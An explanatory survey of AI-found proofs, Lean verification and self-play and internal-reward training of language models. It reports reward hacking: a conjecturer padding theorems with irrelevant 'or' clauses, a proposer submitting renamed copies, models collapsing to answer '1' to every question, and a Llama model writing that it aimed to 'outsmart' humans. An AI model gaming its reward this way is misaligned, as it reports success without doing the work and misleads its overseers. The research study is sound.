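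An OpenAI model has proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof covers every dimension and implies two other central conjectures: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle. The model found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version followed the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. OpenAI chose the problem, and Lean checked the proof. The company calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to work on understanding them.

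People contributed more to the published proof about 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. 3SUM asks whether a list of n integers contains three that add up to zero, such as −7, 2 and 5. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between each pair of points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take time proportional to n² and n³, and computer scientists widely believed that no method could lower either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note written two years earlier in defence of that belief, mainly on the grounds that many people had tried to find such a method and failed.

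An internal Anthropic model refuted both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Both results follow from one new algorithm for multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one when only some entries of the product are needed. Lean checked the proofs in the other two cases, but here Anthropic brought the proof to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, specialists in the field, who checked it by reading it. They also removed unnecessary machinery, added missing citations, replaced a randomised algorithm with a deterministic one and strengthened the result.

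Vassilevska Williams later tried to find out how much the proof owed to earlier human ideas. She gave two public Claude models two published papers and some notes from 2023, in which her student Shyan Akmal described a failed attempt to carry out her approach. Each model refuted a related set of conjectures in under half an hour and, after a second prompt, found the algorithm needed for 3SUM and shortest paths. Without the notes, both models failed in all three attempts at the first step. The experiment is small, with one successful run per model, but it suggests that a large part of the discovery was an approach people already had.

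### Finding a solution or improving the model

A proof checker can pick out a rare success from many attempts, but this search doesn't make the model better at its next attempt or the next problem. Agents that read each other's messages can build on earlier attempts, but what they learn stays in the messages. The model changes only if somebody trains it on the results.

OpenAI kept training the model while its agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the better model and how much from the 130 billion tokens of search. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, which Willison prices at $15 million using GPT-6 Astra's public rates.

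A month later OpenAI released 372 further results in mathematics, each of which took far less computation. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. The model made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Better training can reduce the computation needed for search in this way, and any verified proofs the search finds can in turn be used for training.

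### What an exact check leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses what mathematicians meant. For example, Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, which have no negatives. A translation that overlooks such a convention can turn a hard claim into a trivial or false one. Mistranslations did little harm during AlphaProof's training, but they matter a great deal when the theorem itself is the intended result.

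A dispute of this kind arose over the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of true-or-false variables. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations with Lean proofs. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. If so, the Lean check is sound but doesn't verify the announced theorem.

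Anthropic's refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also depended on a comparison that Lean can't make. AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, and other copies of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it. The site that hosts the paper labels it as only partly understood by people. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, but as of October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen.

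Test suites are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases somebody included. In 2023 Jiawei Liu, Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues wrote many extra tests for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. One problem asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements and then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The program passed all the original tests but failed some of the new ones. In RLVR, an incorrect program that passed the tests would receive the same positive advantage as a correct one, and training would reinforce the mistake.

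Neither kind of check measures whether a result matters. One of OpenAI's 372 results lowers the time to compute a Fourier transform of n data points, a basic tool of signal processing, from n log n to n (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, ignoring constant factors, that saves less than a trillionth of the time. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to deploy the algorithm soon and knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. But he doesn't judge their worth by this, because he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many other things with them, some practical.

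Gaining that understanding may take a lot of work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen complains that one of OpenAI's papers explains routine preparation at length but introduces its central idea deep in the text, as if it were obvious. Yuen acknowledges the accompanying Lean proof but says it "doesn't give me any understanding".

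## Can a model learn from problems it sets itself?

A model that trains on a fixed set of problems eventually runs out of useful ones. It ends up solving most of them either every time or never, and with GRPO it learns nothing from either kind. In self-play, one copy of a model sets problems and another copy solves them, so the problems can get harder as the solver gets better.

Games suit this arrangement well because a program such as AlphaZero always has an opponent of its own strength, and the rules exclude invalid moves. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, point out that an opponent in a game can stay challenging only by improving. In ordinary language, a question can be hard because it is ambiguous or badly worded, and no rule excludes it. Self-play with language models therefore needs some other way to tell whether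 a problem is sound, its answer is right and it was worth solving.

### Absolute Zero: programs as problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a Python interpreter to check both problems and answers. Each problem comes from a triplet made up of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Hiding one part of the triplet produces one of three kinds of task:

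- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
- Abduction: find an input that makes the program give a known output.
- Induction: write the program, given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs. Further pairs, which the solver doesn't see, test the result.

One program that the model proposed keeps a running total of a list of numbers, looks for a later total that exceeds an earlier one by a target amount, and returns the earlier total. For the list 2, −1, 1 and a target of 1, the running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The third exceeds the second by 1, so the program returns the second total, 1. In the abduction task, the solver had the program and the output 1, and had to find an input that would produce that output. It tried the list 1, 2 but worked out that the totals, 1 and 3, differ by 2. After several more failures, it found 2, −1, 1. The proposer had used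 a different input, but the answer counted as correct because it produced the right output.

The interpreter turns proposals into valid problems and checks the solver's answers. The proposer supplies a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program on that input to get the output, which becomes part of the answer key. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

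The proposer's reward depends on s, the solver's success rate over several attempts at the task:

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

The reward is 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 for a task that it gets right in seven. The reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver can occasionally solve.

Training started from a single program that returns its input unchanged, and used no human-written problems. Average scores across coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, respectively. The 7-billion-weight model improved from 56.6% to 61.6% in coding and from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics, although it had practised only on programs. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

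Training the proposer seems to account for only a small part of these gains. When Zhao and colleagues trained a general-purpose model of the same size only as a solver, it averaged 1.4 points lower than when they trained it in both roles. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with the coding model and found that training the proposer added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics. Most of the benefit apparently came from practising on checked programs, whether or not the model had learned to choose them well.

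The interpreter checks answers but not the reasoning behind them. A Llama model trained this way wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need oversight.

### Screening the problems and marking the answers

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separately tested the interpreter's two roles, screening problems and marking answers. They trained a model to predict the output of Python programs, starting from about 14% accuracy. When the interpreter did both, accuracy reached 71%. When it only screened the problems, and the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own attempts, accuracy reached 67%. Without screening, accuracy fell below 1% under every combination of rewards, even when the interpreter marked the answers.

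The unscreened proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, decimal formatting or side effects, so the interpreter's marks carried little information. The team repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every output is a single, predictable integer. There, solvers marked by the interpreter stayed near their starting accuracy of 53% even without screening, while solvers rewarded for agreement fell to 38% or 18%. Screening therefore matters most when the language allows ambiguous problems or when the reward doesn't depend on the correct answer.

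When the screen let through even 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its real accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy held up until the screen let through a much larger share, so it was a late sign of the problem.

### R-Zero: problems without an interpreter

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied self-play to mathematics questions in ordinary language, with no interpreter at all. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If p is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward is

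r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. A question on which five of ten answers agree earns 1 before the penalty, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. After training, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those with three to seven matching answers and trains the solver to give the majority answer, which may be wrong.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of a model with 4 billion weights by about 6.5 points. That model also did better than one trained with Absolute Zero, 49.9% against 46.4%. But the R-Zero model was trained on mathematics and the Absolute Zero model on programs, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of answer key is better. The 4-billion-weight model got worse after the third round, and a model with 0.6 billion weights got worse after the first.

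R-Zero's reward doesn't distinguish hard questions from ambiguous ones. Ten answers might split five to five because the calculation is difficult or because the question has two reasonable readings, and the proposer gets the same reward either way. Aiming for 50% success also doesn't explain R-Zero's gains. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried the same formula in Absolute Zero, and final accuracy fell by 2%.

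### How the problems narrow

Dineen and colleagues ran a version of R-Zero for five rounds to see how the questions changed. They altered one detail, training the solver on the proposer's own answer instead of the majority answer. The proposer settled on a small set of question templates almost immediately. Between the first and second rounds, the solver's measured success rate on new questions rose from 50% to 86% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 71% to 92% for one with 8 billion. Most of the questions were then too easy for R-Zero's filter, which rejects those with a success rate above 70%.

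A measure of the number of distinct question types, based on meaning, showed this narrowing: it stopped rising after the early rounds. Self-BLEU, the usual check for repetition, stayed flat throughout. It measures how many word sequences the questions share, so it can miss repetition when a proposer changes the names and numbers in a question but not the method needed to answer it. R-Zero's repetition penalty also compares wording, so it has the same weakness.

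Vocabulary dropout keeps the proposer from settling on fixed phrases by banning a random 15% or 25% of tokens each time it writes a batch of questions, except the tokens needed for formatting. With 25% of tokens banned, the 8-billion-weight model averaged 43.8% after five rounds, 4.4 points more than without the ban. The untrained model had scored 38.9%, so ordinary self-play had added only half a point. For the smaller model, banning 15% of tokens raised the average by one point, but banning 25% lowered it by almost two.

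The additional variety did not make the answers more reliable. In the final round with the larger model, 1,408 questions passed the filter with the ban and 510 passed without it. A stronger model judged that only 325 of the questions with the ban had correct answers, compared with 163 of those without it. The share of correct answers among the proposer's questions also fell over the five rounds, with or without dropout, from 56–81% to 32–39%.

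### Self-Guided Self-Play: practising for a particular problem

Sound and varied problems may still be useless for the problems people want solved. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, had the proposer write stepping stones towards particular theorems that the solver could not yet prove. They used 3,323 target theorems in Lean and three copies of a model with 7 billion weights that was already trained to write Lean proofs. The copies serve as the solver, a conjecturer that writes practice theorems, and a guide that grades those theorems. Each round has four steps:

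1. The conjecturer writes a related but simpler theorem for each target that the solver has never proved.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every practice theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide grades each practice theorem for its relevance to the target and its clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solved in no more than half its attempts. The conjecturer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's grade.

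The conjecturer's reward is a product:

R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on the practice theorem. It is zero if every attempt failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide's part is

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with relevance graded from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes R_guide zero, and so does a negative total.

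Suppose the solver proves a practice theorem in two of eight attempts, so R_solve is 0.75. If the guide gives the theorem 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. An equally difficult theorem that combines several unrelated alternatives gets a complexity score of at least 3 and receives no reward. If R_solve and R_guide were added instead of multiplied, a conjecturer could compensate for a theorem's irrelevance by making it hard.

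The team ran the method for much longer than earlier self-play experiments and fitted a curve to the share of targets solved at least once after C generations, or model outputs:

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, C_mid and B set the curve's midpoint and steepness, and A is the asymptotic solve rate, which the curve approaches as computation grows. For Self-Guided Self-Play, A was 67.1%, which was 7% higher than for the best method that used reinforcement learning on the targets alone, a difference much larger than the fit's uncertainty of about 1.1%. Reinforcement learning alone left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million generations. Self-play solved almost 10% of these, but it used 8 million generations.

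After 6.3 million generations, the small model had solved more targets than a related model with 671 billion weights solved with four attempts per target (pass@4). But the small model used about 1,900 generations per target, including those spent on practice theorems. It also trained on the targets throughout, and a target counted as solved if any attempt had ever succeeded. The result shows that a long training run can make up for a model's smaller size on a chosen set of problems, but not that the small model would do better on new ones.

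### What happened without the guide

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide and rewarded the conjecturer for difficulty alone, over 80% of its theorems came to have "or" statements as conclusions, compared with under 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so a conjecturer can make a simple fact hard to find by surrounding it with irrelevant alternatives. This is reward hacking, or raising a score without achieving the goal it stands for. For one target about the sides of a triangle, the guided conjecturer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, a useful step in a proof by cases, while the unguided one wrote a convoluted "or" statement.

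Despite these figures, removing the guide lowered the asymptotic solve rate by only 1.6 points, to 65.5%, and the solver still did considerably better than with reinforcement learning alone. The worst theorems appeared after about 4 million generations, when the solver had already had plenty of useful practice.

Showing the conjecturer the unsolved targets mattered more. When the team removed both the targets and the guide, the conjecturer still produced many difficult, provable theorems, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. A conjecturer that received the targets but no training helped only until the solver had mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote.

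The solver can also stall the loop. When it was trained with a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO, its proofs soon lost their variety, and it solved most problems either every time or never. The conjecturer then earned almost no reward and could not learn, so self-play added essentially nothing.

### Rewarding problems for what they teach

The guide's grade is an opinion about whether a practice problem will help. *CompassPlay* instead estimates the effect on the solver's weights. It calculates g, the gradient of the solver's error on the practice problem, which determines how training on that problem would change the weights. It also calculates g_ref, the same quantity for a set of reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

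r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The reward is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. In Absolute Zero's setting, this reward raised accuracy by 1.5 points more in coding and 2.7 points more in mathematics than the difficulty reward did. The mathematics gain is uncertain because results varied by about that much between runs. The method also reintroduces some human labels, because its reference set is 32 mathematics problems with known solutions.

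In Lean, the method used no outside solutions. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the solver's proof served as the reference. The proposer learned to copy the theorem and change the names, which gave a close match. At one point, 96% of eligible proposals were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept that share below 0.5% for most of the run. The corrected method solved 2,031 of Bailey and colleagues' targets, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, and it reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. Each method was run only once, so the evidence that the corrected method learns faster is stronger than the evidence that it would eventually solve more targets.

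Self-play also works with other kinds of exact check. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, applied it to optimisation problems such as those in supply-chain planning. The proposer writes a problem in words, along with its mathematical form and some code, and the solver works from the words alone. Optimisation software solves the mathematical form to supply the correct value. The proposer's reward multiplies scores for the problem's validity, the accuracy of its code and how closely its constraints interact. This reward worked better than one based on the solver's success rate. But the software can't detect when the problem's wording doesn't match its mathematical form.

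### What people supplied, and whether self-play has a limit

People shaped the main run of Self-Guided Self-Play, although nobody marked a proof during it. The targets came from existing mathematics problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, which software had translated into Lean and other models had filtered. People had also built the proof checker. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the conjecturer's theorems for flaws and repeatedly revised the guide's instructions so that it would mark down theorems with those flaws. The final instructions penalise "or" clauses, for example. The guide could therefore apply human criticism to millions of outputs, but it might not recognise a new kind of useless theorem until somebody described it.

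Bailey and colleagues write that "in principle, nothing bounds" what a model can learn through self-play. This is reasonable as a claim about the supply of problems, since a conjecturer could write endless theorems and Lean can check the proofs. Their fitted limit of 67.1% doesn't disprove the claim, because the formula assumes that some limit exists. A few of the targets may also be impossible to prove, since only models screened them for errors.

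Chae and colleagues argue that self-play can't take a model beyond what was possible for it at the start, because reinforcement learning makes solutions more likely only if the model can already produce them. In their tests, models trained with Absolute Zero did better than the original models when given a few attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the original models did slightly better, but that difference was not statistically significant. How much this limits a model in practice depends on what counts as possible. A language model gives nearly any text some tiny probability, and practice on intermediate problems could raise the probability of a proof from negligible to useful. The targets that only self-play solved are consistent with this, although the larger number of attempts may also have helped.

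A more immediate limit is the system's ability to choose good problems. Even Pu, Weng and colleagues' stable runs levelled off, which they attribute to the proposer running out of new problems. Bailey and colleagues kept their guide fixed, but they expect this won't be enough for the hardest targets because the most useful practice theorems will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on which practice theorems led quickly to a solution. Winning remains the right test in Go however strong the players become, but a system that proposes theorems has to get better at judging which ones are worth proving.

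## What happens when agreement or confidence stands in for the right answer?

R-Zero trained its solver to give whichever answer most of its attempts shared. A vote like this needs no interpreter, proof checker or answer key, so developers can use it on any question with a short final answer. It is an internal reward, a training score computed only from the model's own outputs, confidence or judgement. The simplest internal rewards measure how much the model's attempts agree, or how confident it is in what it writes, without any grading.

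### Scoring an answer without checking it

To score by agreement, the model answers question x many times. If a* is the most common final answer, the reward for response y is

r(x, y) = 1 if y ends in a*, and 0 otherwise

Confidence rewards use the probabilities the model computes for each token as it writes. Their entropy, H, is low when one token dominates. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.08 bits. For a response of T tokens, a low-entropy reward is

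r(x, y) = −(1/T) Σ H(π_t)

where π_t is the set of probabilities for token t and the sum runs over all T tokens. Another confidence reward, self-certainty, measures how far those probabilities are from U, which treats every token in the vocabulary as equally likely:

r(x, y) = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ π_t)

Both confidence rewards rise as the model puts more of its probability on particular tokens. They apply to more tasks than voting does because they don't require final answers that a program can compare.

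### TTRL: voting on the test questions

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the test questions themselves, using agreement among responses in place of the correct answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, draws 64 responses to each question, takes the majority vote, and uses 32 of the responses for a GRPO update. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. The MATH-500 result was close to what training on the true answers achieved. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained 15.1 points on MATH-500, but the Qwen model lost 1.4 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

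On AIME, the answer that won the model's vote was right for only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the vote picks a wrong answer but the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the winning one and correctly receive a reward of 0.

The 92% figure overstates how good the training signal is. Suppose two of eight attempts share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other five are wrong in five different ways. Five of the eight rewards are correct, but GRPO gives each of the two matching wrong attempts an advantage of +1.73 and makes the right answer less probable, along with the other five wrong ones.

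Drawing more votes removes only some of the errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors where a less probable answer wins by chance from errors where the model's most probable answer is itself wrong. More votes make the first kind exponentially rarer but the second kind more certain. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, the vote is wrong 65% of the time with 3 attempts, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. The paper's training method makes smaller changes to the model when the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it can't detect a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin.

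### How the favourite answer takes over

He and colleagues worked out what repeated training on votes does to a single question. For a fixed reward, the best solution to the RLVR objective multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), where β sets how closely the model is held to its starting point, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward, responses that end in the favourite answer are multiplied by e^(1/β) and all others by 1. If the favourite answer starts with a total probability of p, its new probability is

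p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and p = 0.40, the numerator is 0.40 × 2.718 ≈ 1.087 and the denominator is 1.087 + 0.60 = 1.687, so p rises to 0.64. Each later round starts from the updated model, and p rises to 0.83, then 0.93.

This calculation shows sharpening applied to final answers, and it does not depend on whether the favourite is right. If the favourite is wrong and the right answer starts with a probability of 0.35, the first round reduces that probability to 0.21 and the second to 0.10.

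He and colleagues prove that p approaches 1 geometrically if the same answer wins the vote in every round and every update makes at least some minimum progress towards the optimum. In actual training, each round takes one step towards the optimum without reaching it. To check the assumptions, they trained on four MATH problems separately, with 1,024 responses per vote. The leading answers began with 7% to 15% of the votes, never lost their lead, and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps. The theorem covers majority voting, but He and colleagues argue less formally that most of the other internal rewards also favour whatever the model already prefers.

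The theorem explains why votes can't correct a wrong favourite, but it doesn't predict that accuracy will fall. If no favourite changed, accuracy on the training questions would level off at the share of questions whose original favourite was right. That share is usually higher than the model's initial single-attempt accuracy.

In practice, the model's most common answer to some questions does change, because it uses the same weights for every question and training on one affects the others. This can do a lot of damage, but it can also help. On one set of competition problems, the most common of 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time before TTRL, while its single answers were right 68.1% of the time afterwards.

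### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They trained it once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on the true answers. On three contest benchmarks, training on votes at first matched or exceeded training on true answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. This is an example of training collapse, in which real accuracy falls while the proxy reward (the score being optimised) stays high or rises.

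The team tried to prevent collapse by varying four settings across five internal rewards, but nearly every combination eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings for majority voting, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. Using more responses per vote made it collapse sooner. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per question and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for the whole first pass with 8 or fewer.

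A KL penalty with β = 0.005 barely delayed the collapse. He et al. attribute this to a conflict between the penalty and the reward. Their formula suggests that the penalty was simply too weak, because at β = 0.005 the favoured answer's odds still grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰.

The five rewards failed in three ways. Majority voting and self-certainty got worse gradually. Self-certainty was the most stable, and in some settings it never collapsed, but it produced the least improvement. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short, because that probability is a product over tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has a probability of about 0.00003. The two entropy-based rewards average over tokens, so length alone doesn't lower them, and the model learned to fill its responses with repeated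 text, which is easy to predict.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 MATH problems one at a time, using the average log-probability of each response's tokens as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. The result depended mainly on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct. That response can differ from the model's default, token-by-token answer, so training can sometimes correct a wrong default answer.

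### One answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO dataset, treating the most common answer among 32 responses as correct. Accuracy on other contests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on true answers. Then the reward jumped, the model diverged sharply from the original, and accuracy collapsed. After 1,200 steps, it answered every question with a few meaningless tokens followed by a boxed 1.

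These answers were perfect by the measure used in training. If every attempt at every question ends in 1, agreement is complete, and the reward doesn't depend on the question. Writing 1 is also easier to learn than solving contest problems. The theorem's assumption that favourite answers stay the same has failed completely here, since 1 has replaced favourites that used to be right.

This also helps explain how a vote with so many errors can help training at first and ruin it later. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, a model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed for a random 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy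 from 85.6% to 0.6%. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, but it can exploit consistent ones by writing "python" or, when a vote decides the reward, by giving the same answer every time.

Shafayat and colleagues tested several remedies. Setting aside 1% of DAPO with true answers was enough to show when to stop training, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every benchmark. Taking the votes from a frozen copy of the original model also kept training stable. Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for three passes through the data and brought accuracy close to that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. This worked even when the team chose the easy problems by the size of the winning vote, which requires no labels. However, the reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, which left the model little to learn from, and the team expects that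 longer training could still end in collapse.

These remedies do not check the votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round, and that checking answers with a tool before the vote can correct this. The tool is an outside verifier, so the training no longer relies on internal rewards alone.

### Why small training sets are safer

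Whether training collapsed depended on the size of the training set. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps. Runs with 512 or more problems collapsed, but those with 32 or 128 did not. The difference between 32 and 512 problems held in all three repetitions.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a small set of questions quickly settles on an answer to each one. Once all its attempts at a question agree, it learns nothing more from that question. A large set keeps supplying questions on which its attempts still differ, so training keeps pushing the model towards agreement until giving the same answer to every question becomes the easiest solution. The team's measurements fit this account. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved only about half as far from the original model as the one trained on 512.

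A small training set doesn't guarantee correct votes. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, every vote was wrong. Even so, the model improved on AIME 2024 and on AMC 2023, another American contest. They interpret the improvement as sharpening that carries over to other problems, where the model's most common answers are more often right. If training on wrong answers can raise a score, a higher score doesn't show that the votes contained useful information.

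### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding its responses at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding a particular incorrect answer added 24.1 points, and rewarding the required format, whatever the answer, added 13.8.

Researchers disagree about how training with random rewards changes a model. Shao and colleagues point to the clip function in GRPO. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.1 past 0.12, but a token at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible. Clipping therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones, so random rewards can reinforce what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping supplies the learning signal. It argues that random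 rewards harm a more accurate model less because it produces fewer wrong responses for them to reinforce.

Another explanation is that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) confirmed the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found that random rewards had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches Qwen models from general reasoning to recalling stored answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains largely disappear on AIME 2025, a contest held after Qwen2.5-Math's release.

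The starting scores may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several reinforcement learning papers for this, including Shao and colleagues', and argue that training should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues found that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% without any training.

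Zuo and colleagues' results contain a similar clue. Before TTRL, a smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut its average response to them from 2,339 tokens to 624. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones is probably failing to finish or present its answers, so almost any reward that encourages tidier responses would help.

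Random rewards have also worked on newly generated problems, so memorised test problems can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model OLMo-2 saved at successive points in its pre-training. On synthetic arithmetic problems, random rewards did little for the earlier copies. They began to work on copies from a later stage, when the developers were using more carefully selected, task-focused data.

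In one test, two versions of OLMo-2, from just before and just after this change, trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later version reached 80.0% in its best run, up from 13.5%, while the earlier one never exceeded 9.5%. But the later version gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, and identifying the best run requires the correct answers.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked for a worked solution to a mathematics problem in a set format, a later OLMo-2 version improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The team saw the same pattern in models from two other families, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The improvement seems to depend on whether the model has abilities it doesn't yet use reliably.

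A gain from internal rewards is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison run that uses random rewards, especially for Qwen models. The evidence from Llama is more convincing, because voting added 15.1 points on MATH-500 for the same kind of Llama model that random rewards failed to improve. This suggests that the model's votes carried information about which answers were right.

### Where these rewards are useful

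The most promising use of this kind of training is adapting a model to a small, fixed set of questions that someone needs answered. When He and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its accuracy rose and stayed up, and it also improved on AIME 2024. However, Shafayat and colleagues found that training first was only modestly better than taking the original model's most common answer. The improvement was greater on larger test sets.

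The point at which a model collapses can help predict how much it would gain from training with true answers. These gains vary widely between base models, and measuring them usually requires running the full training. He et al. instead trained seven models on majority votes and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. This collapse step ranged from 14 to 195. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more, and the collapse step predicted the gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. The seven short runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training.

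He and colleagues describe the test as needing no true answers, but they define a reward as correct only if it matches the reward that the true answer would give. A version without labels would need another sign of collapse, such as the sudden jump in reward that Shafayat and colleagues observed.

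## What goes wrong when a model is trained to please its own judgement?

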